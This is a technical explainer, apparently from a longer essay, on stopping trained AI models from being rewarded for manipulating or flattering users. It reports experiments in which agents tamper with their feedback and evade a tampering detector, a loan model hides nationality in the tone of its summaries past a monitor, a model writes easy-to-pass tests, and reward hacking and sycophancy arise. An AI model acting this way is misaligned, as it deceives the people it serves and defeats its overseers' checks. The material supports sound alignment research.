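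The agent may still change the person as a side effect, and the path-specific objective doesn't penalise this. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, contrast this with impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving a person's preferences away from a baseline. An impact measure gives the agent a reason to preserve those preferences, for instance by keeping a user from developing new interests. Under a path-specific objective, the agent gains nothing from changing or preserving them.

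Researchers have proposed the same operation for shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, in which an agent plans both for worlds where a shutdown instruction arrives and for worlds where it doesn't, and treats the odds of each as beyond its influence. The agent can therefore prepare for the instruction without gaining anything by provoking or preventing it.

### The baseline must not depend on the action

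Replacing the reaction removes the incentive only if the replacement value does not depend on the action, "even indirectly", as Farquhar and colleagues put it. A stop-gradient fails this condition because the value of the detached reaction still changes with the action.

Developers can easily introduce less obvious leaks by accident. They might predict the baseline mood from a conversation summary that already includes the candidate answer, or use the average reaction to a group of sampled answers. Under plain REINFORCE, if the candidate is one of eight answers in that average, an eighth of its influence on the reaction still reaches its own score.

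Farquhar and colleagues add that the usual convergence guarantees require a replacement value that does not depend on the current policy. The interaction example shows what can happen when it does. Suppose the developer starts with the default $a = 1$, trains to the best action, makes that action the new default, and repeats. Over many rounds the policy climbs toward 4/3, the same endpoint as with a stop-gradient, but here reward-based training reaches it too. This happens because each round starts from a person whom the previous policy has already pleased, even though the agent gets no credit within any round for pleasing them.

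The baseline doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive. If the true reaction to the default is 2 and the human model predicts 4, the policy settles at 1.5 instead of 1.25. It then misjudges how much advice to offer, which is a real drawback, but it still gets no reward for changing the person's mood. A developer with a mediocre human model can therefore remove the incentive on the listed variables, as long as the code keeps the baseline independent of the action.

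### Three ways to choose a baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for the replacement value:

| Baseline | Source of the value | When it fits | For the advice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | A simulation of what would happen under a trusted policy | The simulator can run the whole system well | Mood after a plain acknowledgement |
| Rule for natural drift | A rule for how the variable usually changes | The usual course is known, but the whole system is hard to simulate | Enthusiasm for the plan that fades a little each day |
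| Fixed state | The value at the time of the decision, or at the start | Developers can record the value and expect little change | Mood before the person reads the comments |

They regard the default policy as the most principled choice and the other two as heuristics. Recording the person's mood beforehand is probably good enough for a single reply to a business plan. It would not be good enough for months of tutoring or companionship, because people change a great deal in that time even without an assistant.

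*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what goes wrong when a system keeps serving a person's initial preferences. In one example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot trained on those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. In another, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him after he has come to dislike it.

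A baseline that follows natural drift would help Charlie if his views would have improved without the chatbot, but it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and concluded that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. So choosing a baseline is partly an ethical decision about which version of a person an assistant should serve, and a better simulator won't settle it.

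### The ice-cream path

Farquhar and colleagues tested the path-specific objective in two simulations. In the first, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent has three actions:

- The long way always works, but the ice cream melts, so it earns 1 and the episode ends.
- The short way does nothing while the person is on the path. If the person is in the river, it earns 10 and the episode ends.
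- Barging pushes the person into the river and earns 0.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. If the designers had included a penalty of 11 for barging, this plan would have scored −1. But the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty, so the agent's reward doesn't include one.

The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and uses the fixed-state baseline. When it evaluates a plan, it assumes the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Barging and then taking the short way is therefore worth 0, so the agent goes the long way for a reward of 1.

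The researchers also made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. After such an accident, the agent took the short way on purpose, because the person's current position was now the river. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 with the hidden penalty included. The agent responds to where the person is, but it doesn't act in order to move them.

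This example also shows how an implementation can go wrong over several steps. When the agent decides whether to barge, the reward calculation must keep the person on the path in every later step that counts toward that decision. If a developer instead scores each step using the person's position at that step and adds up the scores, as ordinary multi-step training does, the short way earns 10 after the push, and training credits the push. A chat assistant has the same problem if each turn's baseline is the user's mood at the start of that turn and the rewards are summed over turns. Flattery in the first turn earns nothing in that turn, but it raises the baseline for the second.

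### The recommender

The second experiment used a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built to study recommenders that change their own audience. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and the recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Twenty small neural networks trained in parallel for 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst.

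Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that decided which networks to copy, so the cut acted on outer-loop selection. The new score replaced the users' current preferences with one of three baselines: their initial preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, or preferences that shift slightly further towards each user's favourite topic at every step.

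Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The default-policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An older remedy, which keeps moving each network to a different set of users, looked effective at first but led to more drift by the end.

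Preferences still drifted under every baseline. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing users the same topics. Replacing the reaction removed the reward for shifting preferences, but not the drift that accurate recommendations cause.

This is good evidence that the method does what the theory predicts, with little downside, in a world simple enough to simulate exactly. The designers wrote the rules by which preferences change and could read every user's preferences directly, but a developer who works with real people can do neither.

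### Decoupled approval

Two other methods cut the path from action to reward at different points. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider an agent that can tamper with the channel that carries its feedback. Their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks a supervisor to score the second, $k$. Training then updates the policy using the score for $k$:

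$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\tilde d$ is the score as the agent receives it, after any tampering.

If the first action corrupts the channel, it changes the score of an unrelated answer. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount $c$ to the score of every possible answer. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the extra term in the average update is

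$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

The second factor is zero for any policy, because probabilities always sum to 1. Tampering therefore makes no action more likely on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes its feedback, and it can push or throw the blocks. An ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost nothing. Adding a penalty from a learned tampering detector didn't help. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes because it learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time. A policy-gradient agent that maximised only the supervisor's immediate approval tampered in 18% of episodes. Decoupling cut that to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback was out of reach during training. In the Q-learning version, decoupling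 cut the rate from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using immediate approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a default-policy baseline in which the default is a second sample from the agent's own policy. The baseline therefore changes with the policy. In the interaction example, if one sampled action sets the person's mood and training scores another, the policy settles at $a = 4/3$. Decoupling has roughly the same effect in reward-based training as a stop-gradient has in training by backpropagation.

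Replacing the reaction still leaves the agent two ways to influence the supervisor's scores. The supervisor has to read the second answer to score it, so that answer can flatter the supervisor directly. The first action can also raise the scores of later answers like itself, which Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandising action. For instance, an assistant might persuade its user that warm praise is a sign of expertise.

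The two answers with quality scores of 1.0 (honest) and 0.7 (flattering) illustrate the second route. Suppose that carrying out a flattering action adds 0.7 to the score of any flattering answer and nothing to an honest one. If the policy flatters with probability $p$, a flattering answer scores $0.7 + 0.7p$ on average, which exceeds the honest answer's 1.0 once $p$ is above about 43%. Training therefore removes the flattery if $p$ starts below that level and reinforces it if $p$ starts above. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their guarantee could still hold despite such actions if they are rare enough.

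### MONA

*MONA* cuts the link between an action and everything that happens after the current step. Its name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the later rewards it leads to. Under this method it earns credit only for

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

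One experiment used a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash to review loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants, and a monitor did not detect this. The model did not learn to do this when trained with MONA. In a second task, a model wrote tests for its own code. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA produced better code.

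In a further experiment, the researchers let a frozen model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval score. Hacking returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality. A frozen simulated user has the same role as that model when it continues the conversation before a judge scores it. Training on a single step doesn't help much if the score for that step depends on what a predictable listener does next.

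MONA still lets an agent influence its reward within a single step. The theorem behind it leaves the agent with a control incentive on the approval, and the paper gives sycophancy as an example of something MONA can't prevent. An assistant trained this way gains nothing by charming a user in the first turn to get a better rating in the fifth. But if the approval comes from the person it is flattering, it can still earn 1.6 for flattery in the first turn, against 1.2 for honesty. Replacing the reaction within each turn would prevent this, so the two methods complement each other.

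MONA also keeps an agent from learning strategies that work for reasons no overseer foresees. The paper's example is Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts at the time. Basing approval more on real outcomes would let the agent learn some of these strategies, but also more reward hacks.

A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), shows how much MONA depends on the approval signal. It uses the original paper's third task, a small grid on which an agent can block a camera and so score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with perfect approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple learned classifiers. The best version showed no hacking, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of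 the time. These were short pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and most used one random seed. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so the result is better evidence about the difficulty of learning good approval than about safety.

The three cuts compare as follows:

| Method | What no longer earns credit | What still can |
|---|---|---|
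| Reaction replacement | Changing the listed human variables | Influence through variables that are not on the list |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering that raises the scores of all answers equally | Flattering the supervisor, or raising the scores of similar answers |
| MONA | Setting up rewards in later steps | Influence that pays off within the current step |

### Conversations that stop making sense

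In a conversation, the person's reaction also determines what they say next. Suppose the default first reply is "Thanks, I've received your plan", and the human model predicts that the user will answer "So what should I fix?" If training inserts that answer after a candidate reply that already lists five problems, the user seems not to have read the reply. The assistant repeats itself, and the judge scores an unrealistic exchange. A policy trained on many such exchanges would learn to deal with confused users.

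The reaction has to be replaced at every turn, not only the first, because praise in the first turn can affect the user's mood in the third through the turns in between. Farquhar and colleagues' objective cuts the arrows into the delicate variables at every later step. One way to do this is to simulate two conversations. In the first, the assistant gives default replies throughout, and the software records the user's mood at each turn. In the second, the assistant gives its real replies, and the simulated user takes their mood from the recording and their information from the current conversation. Every answer sampled for the same opening request can share one default conversation, which limits the extra computation.

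This makes the dialogue coherent again, but it depends on keeping the simulated user's mood separate from the information the user receives. The user has to read the assistant's comments to respond to them, including any praise. If praise makes the user write a friendlier message despite the recorded mood, the path from the assistant's action to its reward is open again. The simulated user also never gets more frustrated by bad answers, so the assistant learns little about how to repair a conversation that is going badly.

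*Stop button*, a forum proposal for making AI systems accept shutdown, has a related problem. Its agent would train inside a world model where the human's wish to press the button is set from outside, regardless of what the agent does. The proposal notes that a simulated person whose wishes are replaced this way may behave unlike any real person. The agent could then learn to accept shutdown only when someone asks for it in that unnatural way.

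### What experiments can't measure

Outside a simulator, a more basic problem is that nobody can observe the quantity the objective requires. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects, except those over a single time step.

The difficulty arises when one event affects both the part of the outcome that the designer keeps and the part that the designer replaces. Suppose that half of all users ask a good follow-up question after receiving detailed comments, and half do so after a plain acknowledgement. A good question makes the rest of the conversation more productive, and the reward should count that effect. It also makes the user more confident, but confidence is delicate, so the reward should use the confidence the user would have had after the acknowledgement. If the reward is 1 only when the conversation is productive and the user is confident,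 its average is the share of users who would ask a good question in both cases.

That share could be anything from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if the same people ask good questions after either reply, and 0 if the comments help exactly those people whom the acknowledgement would not have. A trial can show that the rate is one half in each group, but not how many people would ask good questions after either reply, because each person receives only one first reply. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, point out that a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined without being measurable by experiment. Experiments can measure it only in systems that let different mechanisms receive different versions of an input for the same individual. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, notes that even randomised experiments can't refute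 many counterfactual statements.

In a simulator, a developer can rerun the same simulated person with the same random numbers and a different first reply. This gives a definite answer, but only about the simulator. Two human models could match all the available data on real people and still imply different values for the overlap. As with an inaccurate baseline, this affects how well the policy does its job but does not restore the missing incentive. However, a claim to have measured exactly how much of an assistant's benefit bypasses the user's state of mind deserves suspicion unless it comes with assumptions that the reader can check.

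### Losing useful influence

Some assistants are meant to change people. A tutor should improve a student's understanding, and a therapy chatbot should change how its user thinks and feels. Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main value of such systems. If the student's understanding is one of the replaced variables, the tutor gets the same credit for that understanding whether its explanation is brilliant or useless.

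The designer can replace mood and trust but not understanding. The assistant then earns reward for teaching, and for anything else that raises the measure of understanding. Whether that is acceptable depends on the measure. A student's score on a new problem solved alone is fairly hard to raise through flattery. But a student's answer when asked whether they feel they understand is easy to influence, and should probably be replaced too.

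Carroll and colleagues propose another rule, which allows influence only if it is unambiguously desirable. The result must be at least as good as that of doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to hold. A tutor could meet this standard if students would value the lesson both before and after it. But the preferences a person might hold often conflict, and in several of the paper's examples the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

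Milder losses affect ordinary assistants too. *Stop button* concedes that its agent has no motive to manipulate people over the button, but also none to please them unless the designers reward that separately. Similarly, once the advice assistant's reward ignores how the user feels about the comments, the assistant gains nothing by being tactful or noticing that someone is upset. A separate score for considerate writing can restore some of this incentive, as long as it depends on the text and not on the user's predicted reaction.

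### When the person is the judge

All the examples so far include a separate score for the quality of the work, but in many real schemes the person's rating is the entire reward. If the advice assistant's reward is only the predicted rating, replacing it with the rating for a default answer gives every answer the same score. In the two-action example, both answers then earn 0.2, so the gradient is zero and the policy learns nothing.

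A person can have two roles in such a scheme. As the affected person, they have moods, beliefs and habits that the assistant's answer may change. As the judge, they assess the answer, and their assessment determines what training reinforces. Replacement works for the affected person, because training doesn't need the information a changed mood provides, but it can't work for the judge, whose assessment has to depend on the answer. Ward and colleagues note that the control incentive exists even in a single exchange, since the human must see the agent's behaviour before evaluating it.

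When one person has both roles, the designer can try to separate them by asking how that person would judge the answer in the state they were in beforehand. As with any fixed state, this still rewards appeals to weaknesses the person already had. It also requires a human model that takes the person's state as a separate input. A network that turns a plan and a page of comments into one rating has no such input, so the designer can't hold the state fixed.

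The alternative is to give the roles to different people. A reviewer who didn't write the business plan, or a model of such a reviewer, could rate the comments on it. Praise for the author's vision should sway the reviewer less than the author, although a confident false claim may mislead both. A second AI system could help the reviewer by pointing out errors and attempts at persuasion, but the assistant would then have an incentive to deceive that system too, because the path to the reward would run through both.

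## How selection for influence returns after a cut

Reaction replacement changes the reward used to update the policy, but other steps also affect which policy a developer ends up with. Picking a checkpoint, refitting the human model for the next version, or reusing a value estimate from an earlier run can each bring the person's reaction back into training. The policy can also influence people through variables the designer left off the list, or through habits it learned before the cut.

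### Choosing between whole policies

Suppose a developer trains the toy advice assistant on the cut reward, $-(a-1)^2$, and random variation leaves three checkpoints at $a = 0.9$, 1 and 1.2. The developer then compares them on the original reward, which still includes the predicted reaction. They score 1.79, 2 and 2.36, so the developer picks the flattering checkpoint at $a = 1.2$, although no training update rewarded flattery.

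A single choice like this can only pick from what training produced, but repeating it has a larger effect. Suppose each round of training halves the policy's distance from $a = 1$, random variation then spreads the copies by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the developer keeps the copy with the highest original reward. Each round changes the distance from $d$ to $d/2 + 0.2$, so the distance settles at 0.4. The policy ends up at $a = 1.4$ even though every gradient step pushes it toward 1.

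*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether this happens in practice. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's behaviour causes in its own data, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes. If such a shift would improve the system's score, there is an incentive to cause it. The incentive is hidden if the learning method does not respond to it.

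Their outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts every learner's settings, such as the size of each update step.

They wrote two small tests. In one, a system forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if its forecast for one number is above 0.5, the other number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. The distorted forecast adds just over 0.25 to the average squared error, so it reduces the overall error if the other number's variance is larger than that.

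The other test, which can also be adapted to language models, is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current step's reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE and gave it no credit for later rewards, the same restriction MONA uses. Such an agent should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the agent is giving up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances.

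Without the outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. With population-based training as the outer loop, large populations often failed, and shorter intervals between selections made failure more likely. The reward and the inner updates were the same in both cases. In the researchers' simulated recommender, the outer loop similarly increased the drift in users' interests.

Agents failed even when selection followed every step, so the outer loop's longer measurement period cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose five agents are all cooperating and one switches to defection. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so selection copies it over a neighbour. On the next step the neighbour, now also a defector, earns 0.5 because its own last move was to cooperate, while the original defector earns −0.5. One step later both defectors earn −0.5, and selection begins to replace them with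 cooperators. Each agent's score depends on its own earlier moves, so selection can favour cooperation without adding up rewards over time.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that improves its circumstances then leaves the benefit to a competitor, so it gains no advantage from the improvement in the next selection. In both tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

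Swapping works only if the copies stay interchangeable. In the recommender, the groups of users became less alike, so a recommender that suited one group could do badly with the next. Swapping had no clear effect on drift there when combined with population-based training, and made learning harder when used without it. Swapping also cannot help with flattery that is rewarded within a single step, because the agent collects the reward before it is swapped.

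Developers of language assistants have less formal outer loops. They may compare checkpoints by a simulated user's ratings, or run a trial and launch the version whose users return most often. The best protection is to select with the same cut reward used for the updates, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they applied their path-specific objective to the selection step. This is difficult in a trial with real users, because nobody can observe how those users would have felt after a default answer. A developer can still choose the version by an independent check of the work and use return visits only to detect faults.

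### Refitting the human model on people the agent has changed

Freezing protects the human model from the policy only until the developer updates that model. Suppose the first version of an assistant flatters its users for six months, and they come to expect praise. The developer fits a new human model to their ratings, freezes it, and trains the second version with reaction replacement. Nothing in the second run rewards changing people, but the baseline reaction reflects people the first version has already changed.

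As in the interaction example, a higher baseline reaction moves the policy further from $a = 1$. If the resulting version makes its users even more receptive, the next baseline will be higher again.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a loop of this kind mathematically. In each round, a model generates several candidates, users pick the one they like best, and the developer trains the next model on their picks. Users' preferences meanwhile drift toward whatever the model produces. If $p_t(x)$ is the share of output $x$ in round $t$ and $w_t$ describes the users' preferences, then

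$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,q(x), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \beta\,\big(\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}) - w_t\big)$$

where $H_t(x)$ is how strongly users' choices amplify $x$, $\bar\varphi$ is the average of the outputs' features, and $\beta$ is the speed at which preferences adapt. The distribution $q$ is a fixed set of real data, and $\eta$ is the share of training data that comes from users' picks.

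When all the data comes from users' picks ($\eta = 1$), the system can settle on any single output, and users will have come to prefer it. Wei and colleagues prove that an output will eventually take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' preferences.

In simple cases, a small initial lead can be enough for one kind of answer to take over. Suppose answers are either honest or flattering, and the two kinds have unrelated features. Users start out indifferent, choose among very many candidates with a sharpness of 1, and move halfway toward the model's output each round. If 55% of answers are flattering at first, the formulas give about 66% after five rounds and 95% after ten. If 45% are flattering at first, honest answers take over instead. The outcome therefore depends on the first model, and the developer can't learn from it what people wanted before they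 used the model.

Fixed reference data can prevent this. If half of each round's training data comes from a reference set with equal numbers of honest and flattering answers, the flattering share returns to 50%. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, training reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point. Their bound is very conservative, though. At a sharpness of 1, it limits the effect of users' choices with a constant of about 139, so the guarantee holds only if users' picks make up less than 1% of the data.

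The model describes content that users select, which is a simpler case than an assistant trained against a human model, but the remedy should still apply. A developer can include the original human data every time it refits the human model, or collect new data from people who have not used the assistant. Such people become harder to find as the assistant spreads, and they may differ from its users in other ways.

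#### A human model can learn tastes that nobody has

The policy can also distort the human model without changing anyone's preferences, because the developer usually collects ratings on the policy's own answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a language model so that its better answers to certain prompts tended to mention "AI" and its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.

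When two answers had similar content, the judge chose the one without "AI" in 79.4% of cases. But in 41% of the training pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse occurred in only 0.12%. When people labelled a sample in the same way, the imbalance was similar (36% against 1.3%). The reward model therefore learned to favour the word, and scored the answer containing it higher in 77% of matched pairs.

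Training with PPO against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. Picking the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The same approach amplified brand promotion, sexist claims and statements about self-preservation.

Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias on purpose, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often it arises naturally. They do show how the next human model could learn to treat praise as a sign of quality if the assistant's most careful answers also contain the most praise. Holding the user's mood constant would not help then, because praise would raise the refitted model's score for the work itself. Existing remedies, including specialised reward models and repeated rounds of data collection, either failed to solve the problem or made the answers worse.

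A related loop could arise in training conversations. Suppose a judge rewards an assistant for correcting earlier mistakes, and a previous version of the assistant wrote the earlier turns. A habit of making small, easily corrected mistakes would lose some reward at first but give later versions more mistakes to correct. This is a conjecture, but developers can guard against it by taking the earlier turns from a fixed source.

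### A value function that still counts the reaction

Some reward-based methods judge an action partly by a learned estimate of what will follow it. A common version scores the action at step $t$ by

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $V$ is a learned value function that predicts future reward from a situation, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. The last term does no harm, because the situation $s_t$ exists before the agent acts. The middle term depends on the action, since the next situation includes the user's reply.

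Suppose a developer replaces the reaction in $r_t$ but keeps a value function from an earlier run, trained on the full rewards. In the two-action example, the honest answer now earns an immediate reward of 1.2 and the flattering one 0.9. But the old value function predicts 0.2 more reward from a user who has just read the honest answer, and 0.9 more from one who has just read the flattering answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the totals are 1.4 and 1.8, and the gradient on the flattery logit goes from $-0.075$ to $+0.1$, its value before the cut. The flattering answer has the higher total whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.43.

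The same thing happens if the value function is new but its training code reads logged ratings instead of the replaced rewards. Searching the reward function for the human model's output would not reveal the problem.

A developer can fit a fresh value function to the replaced rewards, keeping the listed variables at their recorded baseline in every later step. Alternatively, the developer can add up the replaced rewards that actually followed each action, so that the value function enters only through $V(s_t)$. Any reaction it has learned then adds noise without favouring flattery. GRPO has no value function, so this problem does not arise.

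The closest experimental evidence comes from another part of the study by Krueger and colleagues. They trained a Q-learning agent on the prisoner's dilemma and again gave it no credit for later rewards. If cooperation and defection were equally common as the previous move, the agent would estimate a value of 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so it would defect. But the agent mostly observes the rewards that follow whichever move it has been making, so its estimates include some of the effect of earlier moves.

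In 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. This required a special starting point; without it, the agent always learned to defect. Context swapping prevented the failure in every run. The experiment shows that value estimates can reintroduce an effect the designer thought they had excluded, but it does not test a value function trained on uncut rewards.

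### Variables that move together

Even if every number in training uses the replaced reaction, the replacement may not do what the designer intended. For example, a mobile game might choose opponents for its players. New players who lose to someone with an expensive weapon often conclude that the weapon made the difference, and buy it. The designer doesn't want the matching system to be rewarded for this, so the system scores each match by the purchases it would expect if the player still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

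Restoring the player's original ranking of the items works if the match changes only that ranking. Suppose a plain sword and a more expensive, flashy sword are equally good, and a player learns the same skills from losing to either. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the plain sword whichever one they lose to, so it gains nothing by showing off the flashy one.

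Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace that is just as good but needs different skills. Someone who loses to a mace starts to learn how maces work, and also starts to think that maces are better. Let the sword cost 5 and the mace 20:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | How the player ranks the weapons | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Equal | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace first | 20 |
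| Mace | Mace | Equal (original ranking restored) | Unknown |

The scoring rule depends on the prediction for the last row, but the game never produces that row. A model that attributes purchases to the ranking will predict 5 there, and the replacement will work. A model that attributes purchases to skill will predict 20, and the matching system will keep choosing opponents with maces. Both models fit all the data. A linear model fitted to keep its weights small would split the effect evenly between the two variables and predict 12.5, which removes half of the advantage.

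More data of the same kind would not settle the question. A flexible model might find a few unusual players who learned to use the mace without changing their ranking, perhaps because they didn't care which weapon was stronger. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on how those few players behaved.

The method still succeeds by Everitt and colleagues' definition. No path runs from the match through the changed ranking to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on the ranking, and any change to the ranking is only a side effect.

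That defence is correct, but the term "side effect" understates the problem. The skill variable carries nearly the same information as the ranking, so rewarding one selects for the other. This system would therefore choose the same manipulative match as one rewarded for changing the ranking, and the effect on the player would be the same.

Cutting a path therefore suppresses an incentive rather than eliminating it. The system still gains from higher purchases and can still affect the ranking. The designer could add skill to the list of replaced variables, then add the next variable that stands in for it, and so on. Each addition reduces the remaining pressure but also makes the system worse at its job. A designer who wanted no such pressure at all could have the game choose opponents at random.

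Breaking the correlation in the data is usually better than extending the list indefinitely. Some players could learn to use a mace in a practice level, without a defeat that makes the mace look powerful, and the game could then record what they buy. In the advice case, the human model needs examples of people who understood the comments but weren't pleased by them, and of people who were pleased but didn't understand them.

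Hahm and colleagues provide some evidence that correlation alone can be enough for selection to favour a trait. When they replaced their biased reward model with independent ones that did not favour the word "AI", best-of-n selection still increased the word's use, because the policy's better answers contained it. When they made answers with and without the word equally good, the increase disappeared.

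### Influence without a reward for it

Sometimes an agent cannot avoid changing people. If every post a recommender can show shifts opinions, its users' opinions will shift whichever posts it picks. Similarly, interests drifted in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation even when recommendations were random.

Removing the incentive to influence users still affects which influence occurs. Suppose a recommender shows five posts in a row, and a user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes fascinated by pandas and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the reward is instead calculated as if the user's interests stay the same, each panda post has a 40% chance of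 a click and the five together get only 0.66 expected clicks. The recommender then chooses cats. It no longer has an incentive to create an interest that it can exploit later, although the cat posts may also change the user in some way.

Habits from earlier training are harder to remove. A cut changes which actions earn reward from then on, and training reduces an existing habit only if it earns less of the new reward than the alternative. In the two-action example, flattery declines because its quality score is 0.7 and the honest answer's is 1.0. If both answers scored 1.0, they would earn the same replaced reward, and the gradient on the flattery logit would be zero. A policy that flattered 90% of the time before the cut would then, on average, continue to do so.

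Many training schemes also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, which helps to preserve old habits. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on this difference, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of the run. If $\lambda = 0.3$ and the honest answer earns 0.3 more reward, a policy that starts at 50% flattery ends at 27%. One that starts at 90% ends at 77%, although the reward is identical and contains no trace of the user's reaction.

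A developer who wants to remove such a habit has to start from an earlier policy or penalise the habit directly. Williams and colleagues' experiments with safety data suggest that penalising it may not be easy, although their training was still rewarding the manipulation. In either case, cutting the path from action to reward in the final training run does not rule out habits learned earlier. The starting model may have learned to please people from a previous run or from the human text it first trained on.

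### Consequence invariance

LawZero, a research organisation developing a system called the Scientist AI, has published the strictest standard for keeping such influence out of training. The system's core is a predictor that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. A predictor could learn to make its forecasts come true, or to give answers that lead to outcomes it has come to favour.

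*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to be consequence-invariant. Nothing in the training objective, the update rule or the choice of checkpoint may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the observed or predicted effects of deploying its answers. A developer who picked a checkpoint by its forecasting errors after release would break this rule, because a predictor can also reduce those errors by changing the world.

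The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe training questions about how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. They also acknowledge that the rule excludes anything like standard reinforcement learning.

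The formal version uses a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Write $\nu(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that a training update turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$. Bengio and colleagues require that

$$\nu(Q \to Q') = \nu(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled copy the same way, so it cannot favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

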